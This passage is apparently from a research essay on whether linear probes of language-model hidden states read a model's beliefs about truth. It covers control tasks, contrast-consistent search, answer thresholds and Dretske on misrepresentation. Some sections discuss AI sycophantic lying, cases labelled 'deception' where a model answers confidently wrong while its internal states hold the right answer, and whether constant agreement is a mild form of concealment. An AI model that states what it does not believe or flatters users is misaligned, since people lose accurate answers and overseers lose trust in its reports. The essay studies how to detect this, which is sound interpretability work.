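Usable information reflects the processing the model has done. No simple classifier could learn from a few thousand raw sentences which cities lie in which countries, so if the same classifier succeeds on a middle layer, the network has made those facts accessible. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates the point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. It also defines the usable information that remains once another variable is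 known. If that variable is the model's own answer, the remaining information is a natural measure of the surplus, and it comes to 0.37 bits in the nine-cue example. But usable information measures what an observer could work out from the model's state, so the probe could use those 0.37 bits even if the model never counts the votes.

Pimentel and colleagues suggested a related comparison. Take a function c that strips something out of the representation, such as the context of a word, and compute the gain:

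G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" found that BERT gave at most 12% more information about grammatical relations than word vectors that ignored context. For parts of speech, it beat those vectors in only five of eleven languages. Some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory and happened because finite training data made the richer representation harder to decode. The equivalent test for truth probes would compare the probe with a classifier that uses only a statement's surface features, and some researchers have found that such a classifier is as accurate as the probe.

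### Control tasks and untrained networks

A more practical worry is that the probe has simply memorized its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. Then they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these random labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. They define

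selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network learned the control's meaningless labels almost as well. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily tell which word a state belongs to in the first layer, which helps it memorize.

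*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the test as a check on probe accuracy, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists selectivity as one of five criteria for judging truth probes. Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language.

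Selectivity has a more serious limitation for this question, because a probe can make the judgement itself by weighing evidence, without memorizing anything that a control task would detect. The nine-cue probe has ten adjustable numbers, far too few to memorize random labels for thousands of statements. It would score about 50% on a control task and have a selectivity of about 33 points, so it would pass easily even though it makes every judgement itself.

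Another control keeps the network's design but replaces its trained weights with random ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained four kinds of probe on layer 12, using statements about how to classify animals, and tested them on a held-out 30%. With random weights, the probes separated true statements from false ones little or no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50. With the trained weights, all four AUCs were 1.0.

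Bao and colleagues infer that the model's training, not the probe, produces the direction separating true from false statements. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the probe needs something the model learned. If the uncle were replaced by a coin, the forecaster's accuracy would collapse too, but that wouldn't show that the forecasts had been the uncle's opinions. A model with random weights can also still carry information that a probe can use. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) cites work in which untrained networks outperformed many trained ones at several tasks, including identifying the words in a sentence.

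A trained model can also encode information it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. In artificial tasks, probes could detect properties with accuracy well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the data. A probe's success therefore cannot show that a model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see what happens to the output.

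### Properties that coincide with truth

To test what supervised probes learn, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers. The probe on the last layer was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, a topic held out of training. When they negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%.

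Levinstein and Herrmann tried to fix this by adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original, un-negated scientific facts. The probe was then trained on the positive version of every fact in the test, as well as on examples of negation, but its accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%.

| Layer of LLaMA 30b | Facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, after training that included negations |
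|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

On sentences containing "not", a probe that had lost all trace of the facts would be right about half the time. A probe whose output was unaffected by "not", but which otherwise kept its accuracy, would be right less than one time in five. These probes scored between the two, so they were probably tracking something close to whether the two things in the sentence belong together, which is an excellent guide to truth in sentences without "not" but a bad one in sentences with it.

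Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data can only partly solve the problem. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth they can establish and which the model is in a position to know. That excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the statements that remain, many properties coincide with truth or nearly do. Their list includes being

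- true and containing no negation;
- true and easy to verify online;
- true and commonly believed;
- true or asserted in textbooks;
- accepted by the scientific community;
- believed by some particular person.

A probe that tracked any of these would do very well on their original test sets. If the labels contain mistakes, a probe that tracked textbook claims could score higher than one that tracked truth. Researchers can remove some of these alternatives by adding suitable examples, as with negation. But to separate truth from what the scientific community accepts, they would need examples where that community is wrong, and nobody can label those with confidence.

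*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses a case where the true answer always matches the answer the model was told to give in a probe's training data. This can happen when the data come only from situations in which the model complies. The probe cannot learn from such data which of the two answers to follow, however much of it there is. The hidden states still contain a direction that tracks truth, but the probe may not find it.

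The probe's extra accuracy is still real, since a probe that tracks common belief will correct many of a model's mistakes. But training selected that property because it predicts the labels, and the model need not treat it as truth.

### A probe trained without truth labels

If labels cause the problem, a probe trained without them should avoid it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built such a probe in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and its success is the main reply to the view that the probe makes the judgement. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains the probe without labelling any statement as true or false, so the probe cannot learn from examples how to turn cues into correct verdicts.

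CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the model's hidden state for each. They subtract the average state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

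L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes indecision. Two answers of 0.5 cost 0.25. Answers of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and answers of 1 and 0 cost nothing.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, common sense and questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers were 62.8% accurate, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. That adjustment added 4.4 points, slightly more than the 4 points by which CCS beat the adjusted answers. A logistic regression trained on labels reached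 83.7%, which is 16.5 points above the adjusted answers. CCS achieved about a quarter of that gain. The rest may be knowledge that CCS failed to find, or it may be what labels add by teaching a probe to judge.

In a second test, which bears more directly on hidden knowledge, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each prompt to tempt the models into answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The bad examples changed the model's answers but did not disturb whatever CCS was reading.

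Still, CCS does not entirely avoid labels. Its loss is zero when the probe gives a statement 1 and its negation 0, but also when it gives them 0 and 1, so the loss is the same for a probe that is always right and one that is always wrong. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of reading the probe's output and kept whichever was more accurate on the test set, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. As with the forecaster, even if the method found the uncle's opinions perfectly, someone would still have to check the market to learn whether to reverse them.

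The greater difficulty is that many things besides truth come in opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for any yes-or-no property h of a question, however arbitrary. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and define a probe by

p⁺ = h(q), p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. The probe then classifies every question by whether it has an even or odd number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that such probes exist. Such a probe might not be linear, and training might not find it. Which property CCS finds depends on which is most prominent in the hidden states.

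Their experiments showed that the feature CCS finds need not be truth. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. They trained many probes from different random starting values, and many of these learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. A probe that reads the model's beliefs should separate them from Alice's.

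Levinstein and Herrmann had less success than Burns and colleagues even without planting a distraction. They ran CCS on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when one can choose the better of two readings. On the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probe had learned to spot the word "not", which the subtraction of averages was supposed to prevent. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better way of hiding the negation probably exists. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this might not be enough, because once the difference in wording is gone, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

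They also doubt that stricter consistency requirements could rescue the approach. Let P(x) mean that most people believe x. Then for any coherent set of probabilities

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1

because the second event is just the first one's failing to happen. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would therefore be as consistent as one that tracked truth. Requiring the probe to obey all the laws of probability would eliminate some rivals but would leave many.

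So the reply partly succeeds. Burns and colleagues showed that in several models a feature correlated with truth is prominent enough to find without labels, which we would not expect from the nine-cue model. But their method was only slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and a prominent feature may just as easily represent an opinion expressed in the text, or Alice's opinion, as the model's own.

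### Whether truth probes generalize

A probe that makes its own judgements from cues that happen to work in its training data should fail on data where other cues matter, while a probe that reads the model's judgements should still work there. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on newer models, with mixed results.

Bao and colleagues responded directly to Levinstein and Herrmann. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on every topic. With Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B they succeeded on four topics, with Llama-3.1-70B on five, and with its instruction-tuned version on all six. Among the stronger models, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the models caused the earlier failure, and that more capable ones represent truth consistently. They count any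 AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard, but the trend is hard to explain if the probe does all the judging. The result also implies that the weaker models had no consistent representation of truth for a probe to read, so an accurate probe on such a model was probably using something else.

How well a probe generalises also depends on its layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, however, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and a direction that does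 not reverse accounted for about 0.1. By layer 12 both shares were about 0.33, and after that the direction that does not reverse had the larger share.

A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on its own test set while reading a cue that the model has not yet used to work out whether the sentence is true. A few layers later, the model itself seems to have combined that cue with the negation. This is evidence that the probe makes the judgement when it reads the earlier layers, but not when it reads the later ones. It doesn't fully explain the failure on LLaMA 30b, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers there.

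Arithmetic is a useful test of the view, because a weighted sum of surface cues can hardly check whether 37 + 15 = 52. If a linear probe judges such equations correctly, the model must have done the calculation. The study found that truth becomes readable much later in the network for arithmetic than for facts, and that probes fail when a verdict depends on calculating and storing intermediate results. Probes therefore seem to depend more on the model's computation for sums than for statements about cities, where association alone is often enough.

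Probes transfer less well between different kinds of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on three mid-sized models. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed elsewhere, and probes for different tasks relied on almost entirely separate parts of the hidden state. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports better results for a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, worked on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model goes along with a user's mistaken view, but a probe trained on all the domains together detected it too.

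The combined probe's success is weaker evidence for a single representation of truth than it looks. Suppose the hidden state represents truth about cities along a direction a and sycophantic lying along an orthogonal direction b. A probe with weights a + b will handle both, as long as statements about cities vary little along b. It would seem to detect truth in general, even though the probe, not the model, combined the two signals. Transfer to a domain left out of the probe's training is better evidence, and it occurs among the five kinds of truth.

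*Testing the Limits* found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the directions the probes learned, and could make them carry over better between factual tasks. One explanation is that the model combines the relevant information into a verdict only when asked for one. A probe trained on bare statements would then have to combine that information itself, and its accuracy would be little evidence of what the model believes when asked.

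## The view that the surplus comes from reading the answers badly

Forced choice keeps only the sign of the margin, so a verdict present in the model's output scores could be lost when those scores become a word. If so, the probe would be much more accurate than the answers but hardly more accurate than the margin, and the output scores would be enough to close the gap without the hidden states. In the 1,000-statement example, most of the 230 statements that only the probe got right would have margins that leaned the right way compared with the other statements but fell on the wrong side of zero.

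### Evidence and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two parts of a judgement. In this theory, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes a threshold, called the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the average evidence on trials with a signal and on trials without one, in units of the evidence's spread. Two radiologists may have the same sensitivity even if one reports every shadow as a tumour and the other reports none, because their criteria differ.

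If the evidence on both kinds of trial follows a bell curve with the same spread, and half the trials contain a signal, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

best possible accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The best accuracy requires a threshold midway between the two averages.

A language model's threshold can be in the wrong place for several reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer combines the verdict, the word itself and that option's position in the prompt in a single token. A model may favour a word or a position regardless of the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no. It also cites Zhao and colleagues (2021), who found that models shown a few labelled examples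 favour the label that appeared most often or most recently.

Any study that subtracts the accuracy of a model's yes-or-no answers from the accuracy of a probe counts this bias as part of the gap. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures the gap this way on questions about cause and effect. Its controls on the probe are careful and include pairs of items on which the probe's output has to flip, but they would not show whether a large gap came from a model that leaned towards YES on every item.

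### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues designed their logic test to find out where the verdict gets lost. They used 30 proof patterns, each written out in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 sets of premises with a valid conclusion. To each set they added an invalid conclusion that differed from the valid one by a single edit. Most edits negated a claim or removed a negation. A few swapped two parts of a sentence. For example, a claim that an application builds and a module passes its tests became a claim that the module builds and the application passes its tests. They always tested the probe on a proof pattern that was not in its training data.

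Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES 1,200 times, had an average margin 4.6 standard deviations above zero. On a bell curve, about two values in a million lie that far below the average, so, as expected, none of the 1,200 margins was negative.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold on 29 proof patterns, applied it to the thirtieth, and repeated this for every pattern. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same accuracy. Using the median requires no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. No threshold could do much better with these margins. Their d′ was 1.72, for which the formulas above give an AUC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of 80.5%.

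The threshold accounts for 31.0 points of the probe's 39.8-point surplus. The remaining 8.8 points, from 81.0% to 89.8%, come from the probe's better ranking. More than three-quarters of the apparent hidden knowledge was therefore available to anyone who could see the two logits.

Larger models needed less repair:

| Parameters | Free text | Forced choice | Refitted threshold | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
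|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the smallest model, but by only 0.010 and 0.008 in the other two. The largest model's low free-text score comes mostly from the 113 replies that contained neither YES nor NO. This is also a fault in reading the answers, but the threshold doesn't cause it, and forced choice removes it.

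A bad threshold is not the only way for a margin to go wrong. The margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state,

m = u·h

where u is the difference between the weights the model uses to score YES and those it uses to score NO. If u points the wrong way, the margin will miss the verdict wherever the threshold is. In the smallest model, u separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the probe's direction did, and in the 4-billion model the two did equally well.

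A readout can separate valid states from invalid ones as well as a probe does, even when it points far from the line joining the two groups' averages. Villuri and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.19 to 0.26 between that line and the readout direction u, an angle of 75 to 79 degrees. The line may run largely through directions in which the states vary for unrelated reasons, and a good classifier avoids those. Park and colleagues found that the hidden state has distinct sets of directions for knowledge and for prediction. The result from Villuri and colleagues weakens the argument that models therefore have hidden knowledge they fail to use.

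### Changing how the question is asked

If the position of the threshold is an arbitrary result of the prompt, rewording the prompt should move it and change the accuracy. Villuri and colleagues tested 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. Across the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however well the margin ranked the conclusions.

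Some of this is bound to happen, because the answer depends only on the margin. The substantive finding is that the ranking stayed much the same. For each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the AUC of the margin did. Refitting the threshold for each prompt cut the standard deviation of the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 points to 2.2. The threshold does have to be refitted each time, because when Villuri and colleagues carried one over to a phrasing with a very different average margin, accuracy was only 63% to 75%.

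Worked examples in the prompt have much the same effect as a new threshold. Four of them moved the smallest model's average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, and the conclusions stayed in roughly the same order. The examples therefore seem mainly to have taught the model how often to say NO, rather than how to follow proofs better. Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold could have done that, so the reasoning probably improved its judgement.

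Before Qwen3-0.6B had any training that rewards agreeable answers, its answers were already nearly all YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. This makes it harder to attribute the constant YES to such training and so to treat it as a mild form of concealment. The 4-billion-parameter model was already well centred at the same stage.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters as labels, for example B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. In one of these, the margin of the 4-billion model had an AUC of 0.03, so valid conclusions nearly always scored below invalid ones. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but reversing every answer would have worked. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model had the right verdict but attached it to the wrong letter.

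### Telling three failures apart

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to find out why.

| Case | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | move the threshold |
| Misalignment | about 0.5 | high | read the hidden states |
| Absence | low | low | none |

In miscalibration, the margin ranks the items well, but all the margins fall on one side of zero. In misalignment, the hidden state contains the verdict, but the margin does not reflect it. This case best fits the phrase "hidden knowledge". In absence, neither the probe nor the margin detects a verdict.

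A made-up task about an ant on a grid tested whether the method could return a negative result. The model reads a list of moves, such as three units left and two up, and must say whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true end of some other path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer, and a probe trained only on the positions had an AUC of exactly 0.500. The smallest model again said YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information for either to detect.

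On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, and the margin was close to chance, so the result looks more like misalignment than miscalibration. The threshold seems to explain most of the surplus when the model has worked out the answer thoroughly, and less when it has only partly done so.

The diagnosis of misalignment also assumes that a verdict found only by the probe is the model's own. In the nine-cue example, the probe would rank statements much better than the margin does, even though the probe itself produces the extra accuracy. Comparing the probe with the margin can show that some of the surplus isn't due to the threshold, but not whether that part comes from the model's knowledge or from the probe's own computation.

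### When the model writes its answer

Many claims of hidden knowledge come from studies in which the model writes its answer and a probe predicts whether that answer is right. Villuri and colleagues also tried this, asking models to write the conclusions themselves and having two other language models grade them. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while the probe reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the errors were obvious from the text.

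Poor labels can also create a signal where there is none. When Villuri and colleagues graded conclusions by counting shared keywords, 15.7% were marked correct, against 5.5% under strict grading. The keyword score depends on the wording, so a probe that detects wording will seem to detect correctness. Their probe still seemed to do so when they tested it on new proof patterns.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a fuller version of this comparison. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for the catalogue numbers of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and tried to predict which answers contained invented numbers. Their baseline combined the answer, its format, the full response, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. For Qwen, a probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.944 and the baseline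 had 0.989. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUC by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. The catalogue number alone gave an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen, perhaps partly because the same numbers could occur in both training and test data. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states to a baseline that included the full response raised the AUC more, by 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama.

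Another check is to train a probe on a different model's hidden states. If that probe predicts the first model's mistakes equally well, the signal can't be private to the first model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tried this with three models and five datasets and found that the advantage of using a model's own states effectively vanished when the other model was strong. An advantage of about 5% remained on factual questions where the models disagreed. This fits the earlier evidence for hidden knowledge, which also came from factual questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points at most over features of the prompt. It describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

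Not every result supports this view. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested answers cut off before they stated a conclusion. The average and lowest token probabilities predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of only 0.515, and adding the hidden states raised this by 0.243. Two probabilities are a much weaker baseline than ten features of the text, but the hidden states clearly contained information about the coming answer that these probabilities did not.

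### The 2023 comparison of probes and queries

Liu and colleagues had argued in 2023 that probes beat answers for ordinary reasons. They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (crowdsourced claims). They asked how confident each side was when the probe and the model's answer disagreed, and divided the disagreements into three types:

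- **confabulation**, where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure;
- **"deception"**, where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right;
- **heterogeneity**, where the probe and the model each do better on different items.

They put "deception" in quotation marks because they did not claim that the models intended anything. If a model believes one thing and says another, such cases must occur, but finding them does not prove that a model is doing this. "Deception" was common among the disagreements only on the CREAK dataset, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, the probe, the model's answer, or both usually had low confidence.

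Liu and colleagues attributed the probes' lead largely to better calibration. The probes' probabilities matched how often they were right, while GPT-J's own probabilities matched reasonably well on SciQ and poorly on the other two datasets. But better calibration can change a choice between two answers only if it moves some probabilities across the 50% line, which amounts to moving the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) similarly notes that common calibration measures don't separate how well a model discriminates from which way it leans. GPT-J's near-chance accuracy on CREAK may be an early case of a misplaced threshold. Alternatively, GPT-J may have lacked the beliefs, with the probe working out the answers itself. An AUC for the margin would have helped decide between these explanations, but the study does not report one.

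Because the probe had been trained on labelled examples, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs to offset that advantage. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Casper said in his talk that, in further experiments by Liu and colleagues, the fine-tuned model also beat probes trained to be consistent, as in CCS.

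This does not show that the original model already had the verdict, because fine-tuning can teach a model the same things that labels teach a probe. For example, in *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and fine-tuned one of them, OLMo 2, on training data that included about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Sensitivity rose from near zero to values that correspond to an AUC of about 0.94 on newspaper articles from another source and 0.84 on textbook summaries. On students' chat messages, the AUC fell to about 0.34. The features that mark AI-written news pointed to the wrong answer in chats, and a probe trained on news made the same mistake.

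### Where the threshold account runs out

Laubrock also objects directly to the threshold account. A bad threshold can lower accuracy to chance, but it cannot make a model score false statements above true ones. Laubrock found that models sometimes do this even when the answer words are the ordinary "True" and "False". The statements were negated geographical claims, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes ranked them perfectly in every base model, meaning a model trained only to predict text. Converted to AUC, the models' own answers scored about 0.71 for the OLMo 2 base model and only 0.27 for the Apertus base model. Both models also answered "False" almost every time, so their thresholds were off as well. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the AUCs were 0.99 for OLMo 2 and close to 1 for Apertus.

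Laubrock takes this to mean that the base models represented the verdict but misread it. The previous section suggests another explanation. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a probe trained on the set can learn whether the city and the country belong together and then reverse the result, even if the model has not worked out what the "not" does. On this reading, the base models had not reached the correct verdict. When Laubrock trained a probe on statements without "not" and applied it to this set, the AUCs were about 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus, as one would expect if the truth-like direction in the base models ignored negation. After fine-tuning, they were about 0.69 and 0.98.

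Laubrock's other factual statements, which contained no negations, fit the threshold account better. In the six fully trained models (4 to 12 billion parameters), the probe's AUC was about 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the margin's. These gaps are small, but most are several times larger than the gaps of 0.008 and 0.010 in the larger models on the logic task. The threshold account also cannot explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions. That gap concerns the order of candidate answers to a single question, and moving a threshold does not change their order.

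Even on the logic task, the hidden states contain information that the model's answers don't reflect. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 trials wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). Since the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, it must have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right, for a net gain of 22 trials out of 1,200. The gap in AUC for this model was barely statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.019.

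Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and their models small. The gap also shrinks partly because the test is easy. When the margin AUC is 0.98, a probe can gain at most 0.02, so finding out whether a larger model's gap had closed would require harder problems.

It is also unclear what the ranking in the logic task measures. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the conclusions alone, it had an AUC of 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises. Without the premises, the probe could not tell whether a conclusion followed, so it must have been judging how plausible the sentence sounded. On conclusions made false by adding a negation, it reached 0.933. The premises mattered a great deal only when the false conclusion swapped the roles of two things, where the AUC was 0.592 without them and 0.915 with them. Villuri and colleagues did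 not report this test for the margin, whose AUC of 0.887 is not far above 0.817, so the output scores may also partly reflect how plausible a conclusion sounds.

Finally, a margin may rank conclusions well without expressing a belief about any of them. A threshold of 2.93 counts a conclusion as a NO whenever YES was less than about 19 times as probable as NO. Perhaps the model judged such conclusions invalid but had a habit of saying YES, or perhaps it took every conclusion to be valid, some more firmly than others. A teacher might likewise pass every essay but give the better ones higher marks. A colleague who knew that half should fail could use the marks to pick those out, though the teacher never judged that they should fail. The median threshold also relies on knowing from outside the model that half the conclusions are invalid. The worked examples are better evidence for a habit of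 saying YES, because after four of them the model's answers roughly followed the order of its earlier margins. Before them, all 1,200 of its answers had been the same, even though the margins differed.

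## The view that a near-perfect probe detects truth, not belief

The thought experiment ended with a probe that scores 100% on a set of statements, while the model's own answers are wrong on 30% of them. A badly placed threshold, or knowledge that the model doesn't express, could explain many of those wrong answers. But people and models also get things wrong because they believe falsehoods, and a probe that accurately read a false belief would label the statement incorrectly.

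### The argument in steps

1. On every statement in the test set, a belief-reader's output matches what the model believes.
2. The model has a false belief about at least one statement in the set.
3. On that statement, a belief-reader's output is therefore false.
4. The probe's output is never false on the set.
5. The probe is therefore not a belief-reader on this set.

If a probe is never wrong, therefore, either the model has no false beliefs about the matters the probe covers, or the probe is not reading beliefs.

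The argument is valid, so any disagreement has to be about its premises. Let T(s) be the truth value of statement s, B(s) the model's belief about it, and P(s) the probe's output. If P(s) = B(s) for every s in the set, and B(s) ≠ T(s) for some s, then P(s) ≠ T(s) for that s.

By definition, a belief-reader's output always matches the model's beliefs, but real instruments make mistakes. Misreading a belief reverses whether the output is true, so a slightly faulty belief-reader could get a perfect score only by misreading all the model's false beliefs and none of its true ones. Random faults would not do that over many statements, so something in the probe would have to track truth separately from belief.

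The perfect probe's accuracy also can't be explained by saying that it reads knowledge, which is always true, instead of belief. When the model is mistaken about a statement, a probe for knowledge should return "not known", but the perfect probe returns the right verdict. The definition of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use doesn't help here, because it counts any failure to rank the right answer first as missing knowledge, whether the model is ignorant or has a false belief.

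It is hard to deny that a model has a false belief about something in a broad set of hard questions, because models learn from text that contains errors and goes out of date. A model trained before an election may well represent the previous officeholder as still in office. Orgad and colleagues found questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer, as it would if it held a false belief.

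The model may also have no belief about some statements. If a probe is always right about those too, its verdicts on them must come from something other than belief. So a perfect probe can be a belief-reader only if the model has a true belief about every statement in the set.

### Dretske on being able to be wrong

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known account of why a belief must be able to be false. As Feser (2010) summarizes it, Dretske's essay "Misrepresentation" starts from natural signs, which reliably indicate something because that thing typically causes them. Expanding metal is a sign of rising temperature, and spots on the face are a sign of measles. A natural sign cannot be false. If a child's spots come from an allergy, they don't indicate measles at all, so they can't indicate it falsely. For Dretske, one thing indicates another only if, given the background conditions,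 the first guarantees the second. Because indication leaves no room for error, he does not count it as representation.

A state can be wrong once it has the function of indicating something. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature whether or not anyone uses it. Once a builder connects it to a furnace switch, its function is to indicate the room's temperature, and if someone holds a match under it, it indicates the wrong temperature.

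Brains have no builder to give their states functions, so Dretske relies on learning. In Stich's description, an animal has an internal state C that indicates some condition F. Conditioning links C to a movement because C indicates F, and indicating F then becomes C's function. A state that represents something and shapes behaviour in this way is a belief, or at least a primitive one. If C later occurs without F, the animal will mistakenly act as though F were the case. In a passage quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, Dretske argues that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything approximating meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes this as a common view and mentions one possible exception, a representation whose content is "something or nothing", which could never be misapplied.

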